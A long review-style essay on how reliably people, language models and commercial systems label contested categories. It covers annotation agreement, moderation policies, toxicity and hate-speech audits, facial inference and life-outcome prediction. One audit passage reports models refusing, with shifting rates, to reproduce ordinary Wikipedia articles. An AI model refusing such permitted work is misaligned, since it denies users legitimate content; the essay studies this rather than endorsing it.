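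### Fourteen tasks under one procedure

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, took one yes-or-no question from each of 14 published political science studies, such as whether a campaign message attacks an opponent. They drew 100 texts at random from each study and labelled them all independently, without discussing hard cases. Thirteen language models, ranging by date from Mistral 7B (May 2024) to GPT-5.5 (April 2026), labelled the same texts from the same codebooks.

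The table shows how well the three researchers agreed with each other.

| Concept | Texts | Alpha | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative campaigning | Messages from a laboratory election | 0.869 | 98.7% |
| Taxes | Survey answers about climate policy | 0.745 | 93.3% |
| Fiscal policy | World Bank loan conditions | 0.734 | 88.0% |
| Finance | Summaries of European Union laws | 0.639 | 86.0% |
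| Moral rhetoric | Party manifestos | 0.460 | 84.7% |
| Climate as a security threat | United Nations speeches | 0.431 | 87.3% |
| Gun control | Editorials and letters to newspapers | 0.411 | 72.0% |
| Western dysfunction | Descriptions of state media videos | 0.392 | 88.7% |
| Allocation of funds | Speeches at Indian village assemblies | 0.382 | 85.3% |
| Commercial issues | Interviews with American diplomats | 0.372 | 90.0% |
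| Art of rulership | Medieval advice to rulers | 0.363 | 75.3% |
| An adversary's domestic politics | Cold War advice to presidents | 0.266 | 64.0% |
| Enforcement of smoking bans | Newspaper paragraphs | 0.224 | 70.0% |
| Emotive rhetoric | Parliamentary speeches | −0.022 | 53.3% |

An alpha just below zero means that the researchers agreed about emotive rhetoric slightly less often than chance would predict. That fits the idea that contested categories produce disagreement, but the rest of the table fits it poorly. Moral rhetoric has twice the alpha of smoking-ban enforcement, although people disagree far more about what is moral than about what a fine is. The codebook excluded articles that merely mentioned the rules, unless penalties or implementation were "central". One disputed paragraph described a proposed ban in a Georgia town at length and its fines in two sentences. The researchers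 had to decide whether two sentences were enough, which was not a question about values.

Some of the alphas are low because one class is rare. In four of the tasks, fewer than 14% of the labels were "yes", and the researchers agreed on more than 85% of texts, but alpha was below 0.45. With only 100 texts, changing one label can change alpha substantially when a class is this rare.

The codebooks were also very short. Most of the original studies had not published theirs, so Nakamura and colleagues had GPT-5.5 draft new ones from the articles, limiting the definition and each classification rule to about ten words. They then corrected the drafts. The alphas therefore depend on the short rules as well as the concepts. The researchers skipped the usual training round for annotators, and trained annotators would probably agree more.

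### The same texts divide people and models

Models agreed with people more on tasks where people agreed more with each other. In the seven tasks with the highest alphas, the researchers' average alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral 7B averaged between 0.47 and 0.64 with them. In the other seven tasks, the researchers' average was 0.28, and the same models averaged between 0.29 and 0.44. Some models agreed with individual researchers more than the researchers agreed with each other, which can happen when a classifier is close to the accuracy ceiling.

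Nakamura and colleagues then looked at individual texts. They set one researcher's labels aside and called a text clear if the other two researchers agreed on it and ambiguous if they didn't. They measured how often each model matched the labels they had set aside, and repeated this for all three researchers. In the more reliable tasks, the models matched those labels on about 89% of clear texts and 66% of ambiguous ones. In the less reliable tasks, the figures were 81% and 65%.

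With two labels and three people, a disputed text always splits two to one. If the person set aside is the odd one out, the other two agree, and the text counts as clear. So on an ambiguous text, the person set aside is always in the majority, and the 66% is how often the models matched that majority. Tossing a coin would match it half the time, so the models were only a little better than guessing at predicting which way a divided panel would lean.

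Models also disagreed with each other more on the texts the researchers disagreed about. In the more reliable tasks, the chance that two randomly chosen models gave different labels was about 7.5% when the researchers were unanimous and 25% when they weren't. The figures were nearly the same in the less reliable tasks. For most models, small changes to the prompt changed more labels on the disputed texts.

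Experts also disagreed more often on the texts that divided the models. Five political scientists who specialise in two of the topics, climate security and World Bank lending, labelled 20 texts each. They agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts where the models mostly agreed, and 60% of the time on texts where the models were most divided. The three researchers' agreement fell by the same amount. Nakamura and colleagues used few texts and chose them for being unusually easy or hard, so these percentages are weak evidence of how often experts disagree in general.

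The 165 crowd workers, Americans recruited online, each labelled 20 texts for one task. Their labels agreed less with the researchers' labels than the models' did. A company that replaced a language model with untrained crowd workers because a category was contested would probably get less consistent labels. This is a problem for the version of the rule that hands contested categories to people, although a company could hire people other than crowd workers.

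These results don't show that the models were right, because the study has no answer key and the researchers who served as the human standard also wrote the codebooks and the paper. Three of the original studies had human labels for the same concept, and the researchers disagreed with those labels no more than they disagreed with each other, which partly addresses this problem. But people and models could still make the same mistake, and comparing their labels would not reveal it.

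### Rewriting a codebook

Nakamura and colleagues tested whether a better codebook would reduce disagreement on the Cold War documents, where the task was to decide whether a piece of advice was mainly about an adversary's domestic politics or about military matters. One of them wrote a longer codebook with fuller definitions, explicit exclusions, guidance for mixed cases and sample passages of each kind. The three researchers then labelled the same 100 texts again, and their alpha rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached alphas of 0.54 to 0.64 with the researchers, but two small, older models did worse with the longer instructions than with the short ones.

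The design doesn't rule out other explanations for the gain. The researchers had seen the texts before, so some of it might come from practice. One of them had also written the new rules, and they rewrote only one task. But when they randomly assigned crowd workers to the old or new codebook, the new one improved the crowd's labelling too. Practice can't explain that improvement, since those workers saw the texts only once.

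It is harder to tell whether the new labels were more valid. Nakamura and colleagues warn that a rule such as "if in doubt, answer no" can raise agreement while making labels less valid. If the three researchers had settled on a rule of their own like this, they should have disagreed with the original study's labels more than with each other. With the new codebook, the two rates of disagreement were nearly identical, which is some evidence that the researchers had settled on the intended concept.

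The jump to 0.64 may also be a best case, because the first codebook was so thin. Nakamura and colleagues repeated their exercise with detailed codebooks that other researchers had written for their own studies. The three of them reached an alpha of 0.51 when sorting British manifesto sentences into economic policy, social policy or neither, and 0.55 when looking for nostalgia in European manifestos. The original annotators had reached 0.45 and 0.56 on the same sentences. On the policy task, experts with a full codebook were only about halfway between chance and perfect agreement, even though the categories don't sound especially contested.

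When some texts stay ambiguous, the researchers suggest reporting a range. If 30 texts in 100 are clearly emotive, 50 clearly aren't and 20 are disputed, between 30% and 50% are emotive. This is an honest way to describe a collection of speeches, but it doesn't help a filter that has to remove a comment or leave it up.

### Splitting errors between the task and the model

A company that finds its classifier unreliable will want to know whether a newer model would help. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, tried to answer this by dividing a model's errors into a part due to the task and a part due to the model. They used four tasks from education research:

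- sorting learning objectives into six levels of thinking
- classifying a tutor's moves in a mathematics dialogue
- rating how far a teacher builds on what a student said
- rating how grammatical a language learner's sentence is

Each task already had reference labels, which Xu and colleagues treated as correct. They had GPT-3.5 and the much newer GPT-5 label 150 items per task, and two graduate students label 40 of the same items. The students agreed least about grammar, with an alpha of 0.60, and most about the levels of thinking, with 0.87. Grammar has more formal rules than thinking does, so this is another case where agreement wasn't higher on the subject that seems clearer.

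Xu and colleagues assumed that when people and a model both make errors, some of the model's errors come from the difficulty of the task. If people are wrong at rate $h$ and the model at rate $m$, they estimate

$$\text{task share} = \frac{hm}{h+m}$$

and attribute the rest of the model's errors, $m^2/(h+m)$, to the model. They apply the formula separately to boundary errors, where a label is one level off, and to conceptual errors, where it is off by two or more. On every task, the task share differed by less than one percentage point between GPT-3.5 and GPT-5, while the model's share shrank. They concluded that better models fix their own errors but not those that come from ambiguity.

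The formula produces much of this result by itself. Suppose people are wrong 15% of the time and the model keeps improving:

| Model's error rate | Task share | Model's share |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 11.25% | 33.75% |
| 30% | 10% | 20% |
| 15% | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| 5% | 3.75% | 1.25% |

When the model's error rate falls from 45% to 30%, the task share falls only from 11.25% to 10%. The model's share therefore accounts for nearly 14 of the 15 points of improvement, regardless of which items the model now gets right. The estimate would be the same even if all the gains came from items that people also find hard.

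This happens because the formula uses only the two error rates and ignores which items the errors fall on. Suppose people get 15 items in 100 wrong and a model gets 30 wrong. The task share is 10% whether the model's errors include all 15 of the people's, which would suggest that those items are hard for everyone, or none of them. When the model is as accurate as people, the formula attributes half of the model's errors to the model itself, even if people make exactly the same mistakes.

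The near-constant task share is weak evidence that ambiguity limits how well better models can perform. A stronger test would check whether newer models improve on the items that people get wrong. Nakamura and colleagues come closer to this because they compare labels text by text. They found that recent medium-sized and large models perform about equally well on the study's tasks. The larger models should have performed better if the disputed texts only required a more capable model.

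The distinction between boundary and conceptual errors may be more useful than the formula. People made many boundary errors when rating how teachers build on students' remarks, and giving the model 200 extra labelled examples helped a lot on that task. People's errors on the tutoring task were mostly conceptual, and better prompts barely helped the model, although people matched the reference labels most often on that task. Perhaps examples can teach a model where the boundary between categories is without correcting its misunderstanding of a concept, but four tasks and two annotators are too few to establish that.

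### Very detailed definitions

*Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (Berlin and Swanda, 2026) uses much more detailed definitions than the Cold War codebook, which was a few pages long. Berlin and Swanda, who work on AI security at Cisco, wrote what they call a constitution for each category of harmful content. The one for harassment runs to over 300 lines, with required elements, steps for reaching a decision, notes on borderline cases and worked examples. An AI system helps draft each constitution, and a person decides what the category should mean. When models from different companies label a conversation differently, Berlin and Swanda treat this as a sign of a gap in the text and add a ruling.

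In a test of the method, six models labelled real ChatGPT conversations, once with a one-paragraph definition and once with the constitution. The largest drop in disagreement was 57-fold: two models disagreed about whether a user intended harassment in 22.9 conversations per 1,000 with the paragraph and 0.4 with the constitution. Other gains were much smaller. When a different pair of models labelled hateful content, disagreement fell only from 2.5 to 1.7 per 1,000, a difference well within the margin of error.

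These are raw counts, not corrected for chance, and harassment is rare. The constitution also narrows the category by excluding cases such as hostility towards an AI and fictional abuse with no real target. The harassment sample deliberately included 200 suspected cases, but as few as 16 conversations counted as harassment under the constitution. Narrowing a definition automatically reduces disagreement, because two models that each flag one conversation in 1,000 can disagree on at most two in that 1,000. Some of the 57-fold drop must come from this, but the counts alone don't show how much.

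Berlin and Swanda also compared three models with three people on 392 test conversations, all using the same constitutions. For non-violent crime, the people were not unanimous about the user's intent on 30% of conversations, and the models on 8%. The gaps were much smaller for harassment (4.3% and 3.8%) and hate speech (2.3% and 1.4%). The people disagreed partly because, out of habit from other labelling work, they picked the single best category for each conversation, such as filing fraud under "financial harm", when they should have judged each category separately.

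When GPT-5.4 labelled the same conversations under definitions from different sources, the verdicts differed most for non-violent crime, in 209 to 587 conversations per 1,000, and least for hate speech, in 3 to 20. Legal codes define crime, but the non-violent category covers everything from copyright infringement to making drugs, and companies set its limits differently. The test set had no hate speech section, so it probably contained little hate speech to disagree about.

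Cisco's documents conflicted over whether criticising a public figure's professional performance counts as harassment, so Berlin and Swanda's team debated the question and wrote down a ruling. Models that follow the ruling give valid labels under Cisco's definition of harassment, but not under the definition of someone who disagrees with the ruling.

Even with a 300-line constitution, three leading models produced 191 disagreements on the ChatGPT conversations. Berlin and Swanda checked a sample by hand and found that most of these cases were ambiguous, with each model relying on a different passage of the constitution. For example, one passage might treat the presence of a slur as hateful while another exempts educational uses. A person could settle these cases only by deciding how suspicious to be of the user, and the constitution's instruction to be more or less cautious didn't specify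 a level of suspicion.

### Bluesky's rules

In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) labelled 4,000 posts from the social network Bluesky and gave several models varying amounts of the platform's moderation policy, which runs to about 3,000 words. Compared with bare category descriptions, detailed rules roughly halved the share of random posts that the models flagged and raised F1 by up to 25%. The best model had an F1 of 0.60 on random posts, compared with 0.22 for the system Bluesky was using, which caught about one in eight of the harmful posts. The random sample contained fewer than 30 harmful posts, so these scores are imprecise, but the difference between them is large.

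Two of the researchers had labelled every post, and their agreement was high (kappa 0.813), as it was bound to be with so many easy cases. The collection included 1,000 posts from verified organisations, none of them harmful, and 1,000 that Bluesky had already flagged, most of them plainly harmful. The kappa is therefore weak evidence that harmful content is a fairly clear category.

The researchers then examined flagged posts on which two models had disagreed. Two of the researchers independently judged which model's decision was better. They could also choose both or neither, and their kappa was only 0.27. When one model had called a post rude and the other had called it safe, the researchers agreed on the better decision just 40% of the time. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 0.813, because choosing between two decisions is a different task from labelling a post. Even so,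 the policy does not settle how to label some posts, which a single kappa for the whole collection doesn't show.

The detailed rules may have helped most with categories that were already fairly concrete. Bluesky doesn't publish the instructions its human moderators use for rudeness, intolerance and threats, so Majumdar and colleagues used rules from the company that supplies Bluesky's automated filter, which covers labels such as nudity and graphic images. The experiment shows that detailed rules help overall, but it is a weaker test of whether they can define rudeness precisely.

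### Reclaimed slurs

Definitions had less effect in Chance and Chang's *Policy Over Purpose* (2026), an audit of how models handle reclaimed slurs. Chance and Chang tested four general-purpose models, four moderation systems and an older toxicity filter on 300 posts, each containing one of three slurs. Members of the communities targeted by the slurs had labelled the posts as reclaimed or derogatory. All nine agreed poorly with the communities' majority label, with kappas from −0.10 to 0.30 for the three slurs combined. WildGuard, one of the moderation systems, flagged every reclaimed post as harmful.

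The systems did not all perform the same task. WildGuard checks requests to chatbots, and Chance and Chang converted its "harmful" label into "derogatory". The comparison is fairer for the models they could prompt directly about whether a slur was reclaimed, but those models also did badly.

Chance and Chang then added definitions to the prompts, including one that described reclaimed use as an expression of pride, camaraderie or identity within the group. F1 rose for four systems and fell for two. The explanations changed more uniformly, as models began to use the definitions' vocabulary even to justify the opposite verdict. For example, "reclamatory", a word from the new prompt, became one of the most distinctive words in explanations of why a slur was derogatory. Chance and Chang conclude that definitions change how models justify a decision more than how they make it.

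That conclusion is plausible, though there is no common scale for comparing changes in vocabulary with changes in verdicts. Higher F1 scores also don't show that a system has become better at telling the two uses apart. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed, so a program that always answered "reclaimed" would have an F1 of about 0.74. The F1 of ShieldGemma, a moderation system from Google, rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after Chance and Chang told it that reclaimed language is allowed. Its estimated probability of a violation fell for both kinds of post, which they describe as a uniform shift. The fall was about twice as large for reclaimed posts (0.13 against 0.06), so the system may have become slightly better at distinguishing them, but most of the gain could come from flagging fewer posts of both kinds.

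Several things could explain why definitions helped so much less here than in Cisco's experiment. Chance and Chang's definitions were about a sentence long, compared with 300 lines in Cisco's experiment. Their models were also old by late 2026. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the other general-purpose models are much smaller. The two studies also measured different things. Berlin and Swanda mainly counted how often models agreed with each other, while Chance and Chang compared models with the people whose language was being classified. Models that all apply a constitution the same way could still misread a community's speech.

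A longer definition also wouldn't tell the system who wrote the post. The community annotators were told to assume that the author belonged to the group, which is information that moderators often lack. Rewriting the definition can therefore increase agreement about what it means without making the facts needed to apply it easier to observe.

### Labels for facts and labels for violations

An older experiment by Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), *Judging facts, judging norms*, raises a problem that affects even simple, factual categories. It studied a common shortcut for automating a rule, in which a developer has annotators label facts, trains a classifier on those labels and then applies the rule mechanically. If a school bans meals high in sugar, for instance, the classifier detects high sugar and the program rejects any meal that has it.

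The researchers invented four rules, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and online comments. Each rule prohibited three features, such as high sugar content or obscene language. One group of online workers said which features they saw in a picture or comment, without knowing the rule. Another group read the rule and said whether the item broke it. For each rule, each group gave 20 answers on each of 2,000 items. Logically, the two methods should identify the same violations.

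The workers who only reported facts produced more violations than the other group under all four rules. The difference was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments but between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. Of the meals that people found hard to classify, 63% got significantly different verdicts from the two groups. Telling the fact-reporting group the purpose of the task, such as choosing healthy meals, didn't remove the difference.

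Balagopalan and colleagues suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when they know their answer amounts to an accusation. Saying that a dog breaks the building's rules could harm its owner in a way that merely describing the dog as large would not. This explanation is a guess, because they did not test it directly and nobody faced real consequences under the invented rules. Still, the largest gaps were for meals and dogs, where prejudice against a group of people is an unlikely cause.

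Classifiers showed the same difference. Those trained on factual labels were less accurate at predicting people's verdicts on violations, and they wrongly reported violations more often under all four rules. Training on factual labels reduced accuracy about as much as corrupting 20% to 40% of the training labels. A company could therefore train a system that is harsher than the people it replaces, even if its factual labels were perfectly consistent.

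Which labels are valid depends on what the system is for. Balagopalan and colleagues argue that if the aim is to reproduce human verdicts, the labels should come from people who know they are judging a violation. They leave open whether people ought to settle the facts first and then apply the rule strictly, which would make the lenient verdicts the mistaken ones. With current language models, a developer can put the rule in the prompt, but anyone who trains or tests a system on purely factual labels still has this problem. A school that automated its lunch policy with such labels would be using AI only for a plain question about sugar, as the proposed rule recommends, but might still reject meals that its own staff would allow.

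## Audits of systems that apply contested categories

Researchers chose the texts and the rules in these experiments, so the results are only indirect evidence about the products that companies sell or run. In an audit, outsiders test the product itself. They feed it inputs, usually without seeing its code or training data, and compare its outputs with a standard such as users' opinions or later events. When the category is contested, people can also dispute the standard, so a high error rate doesn't always mean the system is at fault.

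### Perspective's toxicity score

For years the most widely used toxicity filter was Perspective, a free service that Jigsaw launched in 2017. It scores a piece of text from 0 to 1. In 2021 it handled 500 million requests a day, and its users included the New York Times.

That year, *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (Kumar, Kelley and colleagues) reported a survey in which 17,280 Americans each rated 20 comments from Twitter, Reddit and the message board 4chan. A comment counted as toxic if its median rating was "moderately toxic" or worse. About half of the comments that Perspective rated at least 90% likely to be toxic met that threshold (the paper gives 51% in one place and 45% in another), as did only 37% of those it rated 80% to 90% likely. The result is usually quoted as only half of participants agreeing with Perspective's highest ratings, but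 the percentages are of comments, not participants.

The researchers collected many comments with middling scores because people disagree most about those. That makes overall accuracy hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain the result for the top band, which they calculated separately.

Jigsaw's scaling of the score is a better explanation for part of the gap. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that used or studied the service, reports that Jigsaw normalised scores against a dataset in which half of the texts were toxic. If nine in ten comments scored 0.9 on such a dataset are toxic, then toxic comments get that score nine times as often as acceptable ones. On a site where only one comment in ten is toxic, acceptable comments outnumber toxic ones nine to one, so equal numbers of each get a score of 0.9, and a comment with that score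 has an even chance of being toxic. The drop from 90% to 50% could therefore happen even if everyone agreed about every comment. The survey can't show how much of the drop came from scaling and how much from real disagreement.

Some of Perspective's errors had little to do with contested boundaries. Kumar and colleagues examined the 100 comments that Perspective overrated most, and 82% contained profanity that participants didn't mind. Perspective scored "holy shit, you are perfect!" at 0.83, although every participant who rated it found it harmless. Of the 100 comments that Perspective underrated most, 39% attacked minorities, women or LGBTQ people.

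Replacing the shared cut-off score with a personal one for each participant raised average accuracy from 37% to 68%. This is weaker evidence for personal filters than it seems, because the shared cut-off was a poor baseline. It was low enough to flag nearly everything, while participants apparently objected to only about a third of the comments. A filter that flagged nothing would probably have been right about 65% of the time.

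Jigsaw discouraged fully automated use of Perspective and recommended human oversight, according to *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025). It also published some of the service's failures, such as high toxicity scores for the sentence "I am a gay man". The survey is now mostly of historical interest because Perspective is closing. Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the service's last day and explains that Jigsaw is turning to "new challenges" as AI develops.

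### Systems that disagree with each other

*Lost in Moderation* audited Perspective and four competitors in 2024, using about five million queries. One test especially relevant to the proposed rule used 50,000 news comments, half of them hateful, that every annotator had labelled the same way.

| Service | Accuracy | Acceptable comments flagged | Hateful comments missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 92.2% | 7.5% | 8.1% |
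| Perspective | 87.8% | 3.3% | 20.9% |
| OpenAI | 78.6% | 17.1% | 25.6% |
| Microsoft | 75.8% | 20.4% | 28.1% |
| Google | 69.9% | 58.4% | 1.8% |

Google's service flagged more than half of the acceptable comments, although the annotators agreed about them. If disputes over the category caused most moderation errors, all five services should have done well on these comments. Some of the difference in results arose because the companies define their categories differently, and Perspective had an advantage because its developer, Jigsaw, had released the dataset. But a customer who allowed AI to decide only "the clear cases" would have got very different decisions depending on the supplier.

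All five did worse on hate that avoids slurs. On a partly machine-written collection of such text, Perspective missed 75% of the hateful examples while flagging only 1.2% of the rest. Its ROC AUC was 0.83, so it ranked the texts fairly well, and a lower cut-off would have caught more of the hateful ones. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025), an audit of the streaming site Twitch, found a similar weakness in a deployed filter, which flagged only 22% of hateful content at its strictest setting.

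*Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million sentences. Fasching and Lelkes built the sentences from templates, combining 125 groups with stock phrases, so they could change only the target of an insult. Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for the moderation service of Mistral, a French AI company. The systems differed most on sentences that praised a group but named it with a slur. For slurs against Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.855 and 0.998, and OpenAI's moderation service between 0.018 and 0.142. Mistral's service scored praise for Ku Klux Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it 0.03.

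These disagreements are partly about the meaning of hate speech. One system apparently treats a slur as hateful in any sentence, and another gives more weight to the sentence's overall sentiment. Fasching and Lelkes gave the general-purpose models no definition, to see which one each model used by default. Their numbers overstate how often the systems would make different decisions, because the scores have no common scale. For example, Mistral's service flags text scoring above about 0.63, and OpenAI's flags text scoring above about 0.40. The audit also had no human ratings, so it can't show which system is closest to what people think.

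Newer models agree more when they all receive the same policy, though not in every setting. In the Bluesky study, Majumdar and colleagues gave the platform's rules to Gemini 3.5, GPT-5.6 and two open models. All four had an F1 of 0.92 on posts that Bluesky had already flagged, but on random posts Gemini 3.5 had an F1 of 0.60 and GPT-5.6 had 0.41. Those scores imply that GPT-5.6 flagged about 5% of random posts and Gemini 3.5 about 3%, compared with the 2.7% that people judged harmful. On a platform with millions of posts a day, switching between these two models would change the decision on tens of thousands of posts daily.

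Models built for safety did worse. Llama Guard, which Meta trained to screen chatbot conversations, flagged 15% of the harmless posts from verified organisations. With Bluesky's policy in the prompt, it still flagged 4%. Shieldstral, a 2026 model designed to follow any policy a customer supplies, flagged 34% of random posts.

Language models may still react to words more than meaning, as Perspective did. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four models on three separate questions about each text: whether its language was offensive on the surface, whether its author had a harmful intention, and whether it showed readers how to do harm. The models tended to flag mild, joking or quoted language as offensive, and to miss harmful intentions expressed without such language. On a set of real chatbot conversations,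 Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 99% of the texts that the original annotators had called unsafe for any reason, but only 16% of those with harmful intent. GPT-5.2 caught 73% of those with harmful intent.

Those percentages are less reliable than they look, because most of the data had no human labels for the separate questions. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 score each text on six features and used cut-offs to turn the scores into labels, so a model that "missed" a harmful intention may only have disagreed with GPT-4.1. The more informative result is that when two questions had different answers for the same text, models often gave the same answer to both. This suggests that a platform can't assume that writing a narrower question gives it a separate, narrower classifier.

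### One day of Twitter

Most of these test collections contain a far higher proportion of hate speech than a real platform does. Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, avoided this by sampling from all public tweets posted on September 21, 2022. Trained native speakers of eight languages labelled 540,000 tweets using Twitter's own policy, with three people reading each tweet. On average across languages, they judged 0.29% of tweets hateful.

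Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online. Scams were 29 percentage points more likely to disappear than neutral tweets, and adult content 17 points, but for hateful tweets the difference was under 3 points by every method the researchers used. Twitter's last transparency report before its sale had presented hate speech as one of the categories the company acted on most. The audit data don't always show whether Twitter or the author removed a tweet, but if authors deleted some of the missing hateful tweets, Twitter removed less than the 20% that disappeared. The platform has also changed owners since the audit.

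The researchers then tested whether automated removal would have worked, using Perspective, several open classifiers and GPT-5.1. None combined high precision with high recall. One cause was the familiar difficulty of telling hate from merely offensive language, which made up 38% of the highest-scoring tweets.

The other cause is that hateful tweets are rare, which would be a problem even if the category were perfectly clear. In a sample of 100,000 tweets, a classifier that caught 95% of hateful tweets and wrongly flagged only 1% of the others would find about 276 of the 290 hateful ones, but it would also flag about 997 acceptable ones. Only 22% of the tweets it removed would be hateful. A rule based on clarity alone would miss this problem, because whether automated removal is tolerable depends on how common the category is as well as how well people agree about it.

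Using scores to rank tweets for moderators worked better than using them to remove tweets. About half of the hateful tweets were in the top 3.2% of scores, so moderators who read that portion would see roughly 22 tweets for every hateful one. In a simulation where moderators read the worst-scoring and most popular tweets first, the staff Twitter reported having would have prevented only about a quarter of people's engagement with hate. Preventing 80% of it in English would have cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that hate persisted because of how Twitter spent its money, not because of technical limits. This conclusion is convincing for the worst content, on which annotators agreed most, but weaker near the boundary, where annotators agreed only moderately and the simulation has no better standard than their labels.

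Ranking by score also requires scores that reflect how likely a decision is to be wrong. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (Mazzoni and Failla, 2026) tested two new models that return a probability with each decision. In several of the tests, one model's confidence was a useful guide to which posts needed human review, but the other's was less useful for finding likely errors.

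### Changes that nobody announces

An audit describes a system at one moment, and companies can change their systems at any time. Jigsaw retrained Perspective without publishing version numbers. According to Hartmann and colleagues' review of the service, other researchers rescored a standard collection of prompts in 2023 and found that about 10,000 had moved from toxic to acceptable and 232 had moved the other way, which cut the number of toxic prompts by 49%. The new scores also changed the ranking of 37 language models in a popular safety benchmark, even though the models' outputs had stayed the same.

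Language models also change how often they refuse requests. From July to September 2025, Dai, Lurie and colleagues repeatedly asked models to reproduce the text of 3,121 Wikipedia articles on social issues and recorded refusals (*Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, 2025). As OpenAI had announced, GPT-5 refused less often than GPT-4.1 (1.2% against 3.9%). Other changes came without notice, such as a rise in GPT-4.1's refusal rate on the topic of Israel's global image from 20% to 60% in two weeks.

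That jump is less dramatic than it sounds, since each topic had only about ten articles and the models' answers vary from one attempt to the next. GPT-4.1 had previously repeated an article on anti-abortion movements, but when Dai and colleagues resubmitted it, the model refused 75 times in 100. Refusing to repeat an encyclopedia article is also different from removing a user's post. But the audit shows that a platform which tests a supplier's model once may soon be running one that behaves differently.

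### Feelings and gender inferred from faces

A system that infers emotion from a photograph has only an outward sign of the emotion, whereas a text moderation system has the disputed text itself.

*Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) reviewed the evidence on how reliably people who feel an emotion make the expected face, and how specific that face is to the emotion. People scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But anger takes many forms, which vary between cultures and situations, and people also scowl for other reasons, such as concentration. Barrett has estimated that people scowl less than 30% of the time when they are angry.

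Suppose workers in an office are angry 5% of the time, and scowl 30% of the time when angry and 5% of the time when not. Even a camera that detected scowls perfectly and reported each one as anger would miss 70% of the anger. Only 24% of its reports would be correct, because most scowls would come from workers who were not angry.

Commercial products also make mistakes about the expressions themselves. In *A performance comparison of eight commercially available automatic classifiers for facial affect recognition*, Dupré, Krumhuber and colleagues (2020) tested eight products on 937 videos of people showing one of six emotions. The products identified the emotion correctly in 48% to 62% of the videos, and human viewers did better overall. The two best products came close to human accuracy when the expressions were posed, but accuracy was lower for spontaneous ones. The test may overstate the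 products' accuracy, because the right answer was the emotion that a video was supposed to show, which may not be what the person felt.

Errors can also fall more heavily on some groups. Rhue (2018), in *Racial Influence on Automated Perceptions of Emotions*, ran official portraits of professional basketball players through two commercial services. One of them, Face++, rated Black players as angrier than white players even when they smiled about as much. The study can't give an error rate for either group because nobody knows what the players felt, but there is no obvious reason why their feelings would differ by race in team portraits.

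The strongest evidence of uneven errors comes from gender classification. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested services from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The services misclassified at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men but between 20.8% and 34.7% of darker-skinned women.

This gap narrowed quickly once it was public. Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and found that the error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to 1.5% at Microsoft, 4.1% at Face++ and 17% at IBM. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, had error rates of 31% and 23%. Amazon objected that the researchers had used an outdated version, and that classifying gender is a different task from recognising individuals, which is what police customers wanted. The tasks do differ,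 but that does not excuse the gender classifier's errors. Dai and colleagues later wrote that the repeated audits helped companies reduce their error rates on darker skin but did not solve the problem.

Making a classifier more accurate doesn't help people who fit none of its classes. *How Computers See Gender* (Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker, 2019) tested commercial services on Instagram photographs that people had tagged with their own gender. The services were right about 98% of the photographs tagged as women and about 71% of those tagged as trans men. They were wrong about every person who identified as non-binary, because "male" and "female" were the only possible outputs. A company could add a third class, but a photograph still would not show how someone identifies.

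Better training data can reduce differences in error rates between groups, as the gender audits show. Resolving a dispute over the classes requires deciding which classes to use, if any. Because faces are weak evidence of feelings, inferring emotion requires other evidence. Newer models that also process speech and surroundings may get some of it, which would improve their guesses without making faces any more informative. Microsoft instead withdrew emotion and gender inference from its face service.

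### Predicting how lives turn out

Systems that predict social outcomes often use clearer categories than moderation filters do. Records usually show whether a landlord evicted a family or an employer laid someone off. If clear categories were enough, these systems should work well.

The Fragile Families Challenge is the best test of this. Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*. It used a study that had followed 4,242 American families since a child's birth, collecting nearly 13,000 variables by the time the child was nine. The organisers had also collected data at age 15 but had not yet released it. They gave researchers the earlier data, along with the age-15 outcomes for half of the families, and asked them to predict six outcomes for the rest:

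- the child's school grades
- the child's "grit", or perseverance
- whether the family had been through an eviction
- the family's material hardship
- whether the main caregiver had lost a job
- whether the caregiver had taken part in job training

This design prevents the usual ways of exaggerating accuracy. Everybody had the same data, and nobody could adjust a model to fit the final test cases, because the organisers kept those outcomes secret. They scored the 160 teams with

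$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

where $y_i$ is the real outcome for family $i$, $\hat{y}_i$ is the prediction and $\bar{y}$ is the average outcome in the training data. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that predicts the average for every family scores about 0.

The best scores were about 0.2 for hardship and grades and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. A score of 0.2 means the typical error was only about 11% smaller than the error from predicting the average for everyone, and a score of 0.05 means it was less than 3% smaller. The winning models were only slightly better than a simple model with four variables, three about the mother at the child's birth and one an earlier measure related to the outcome.

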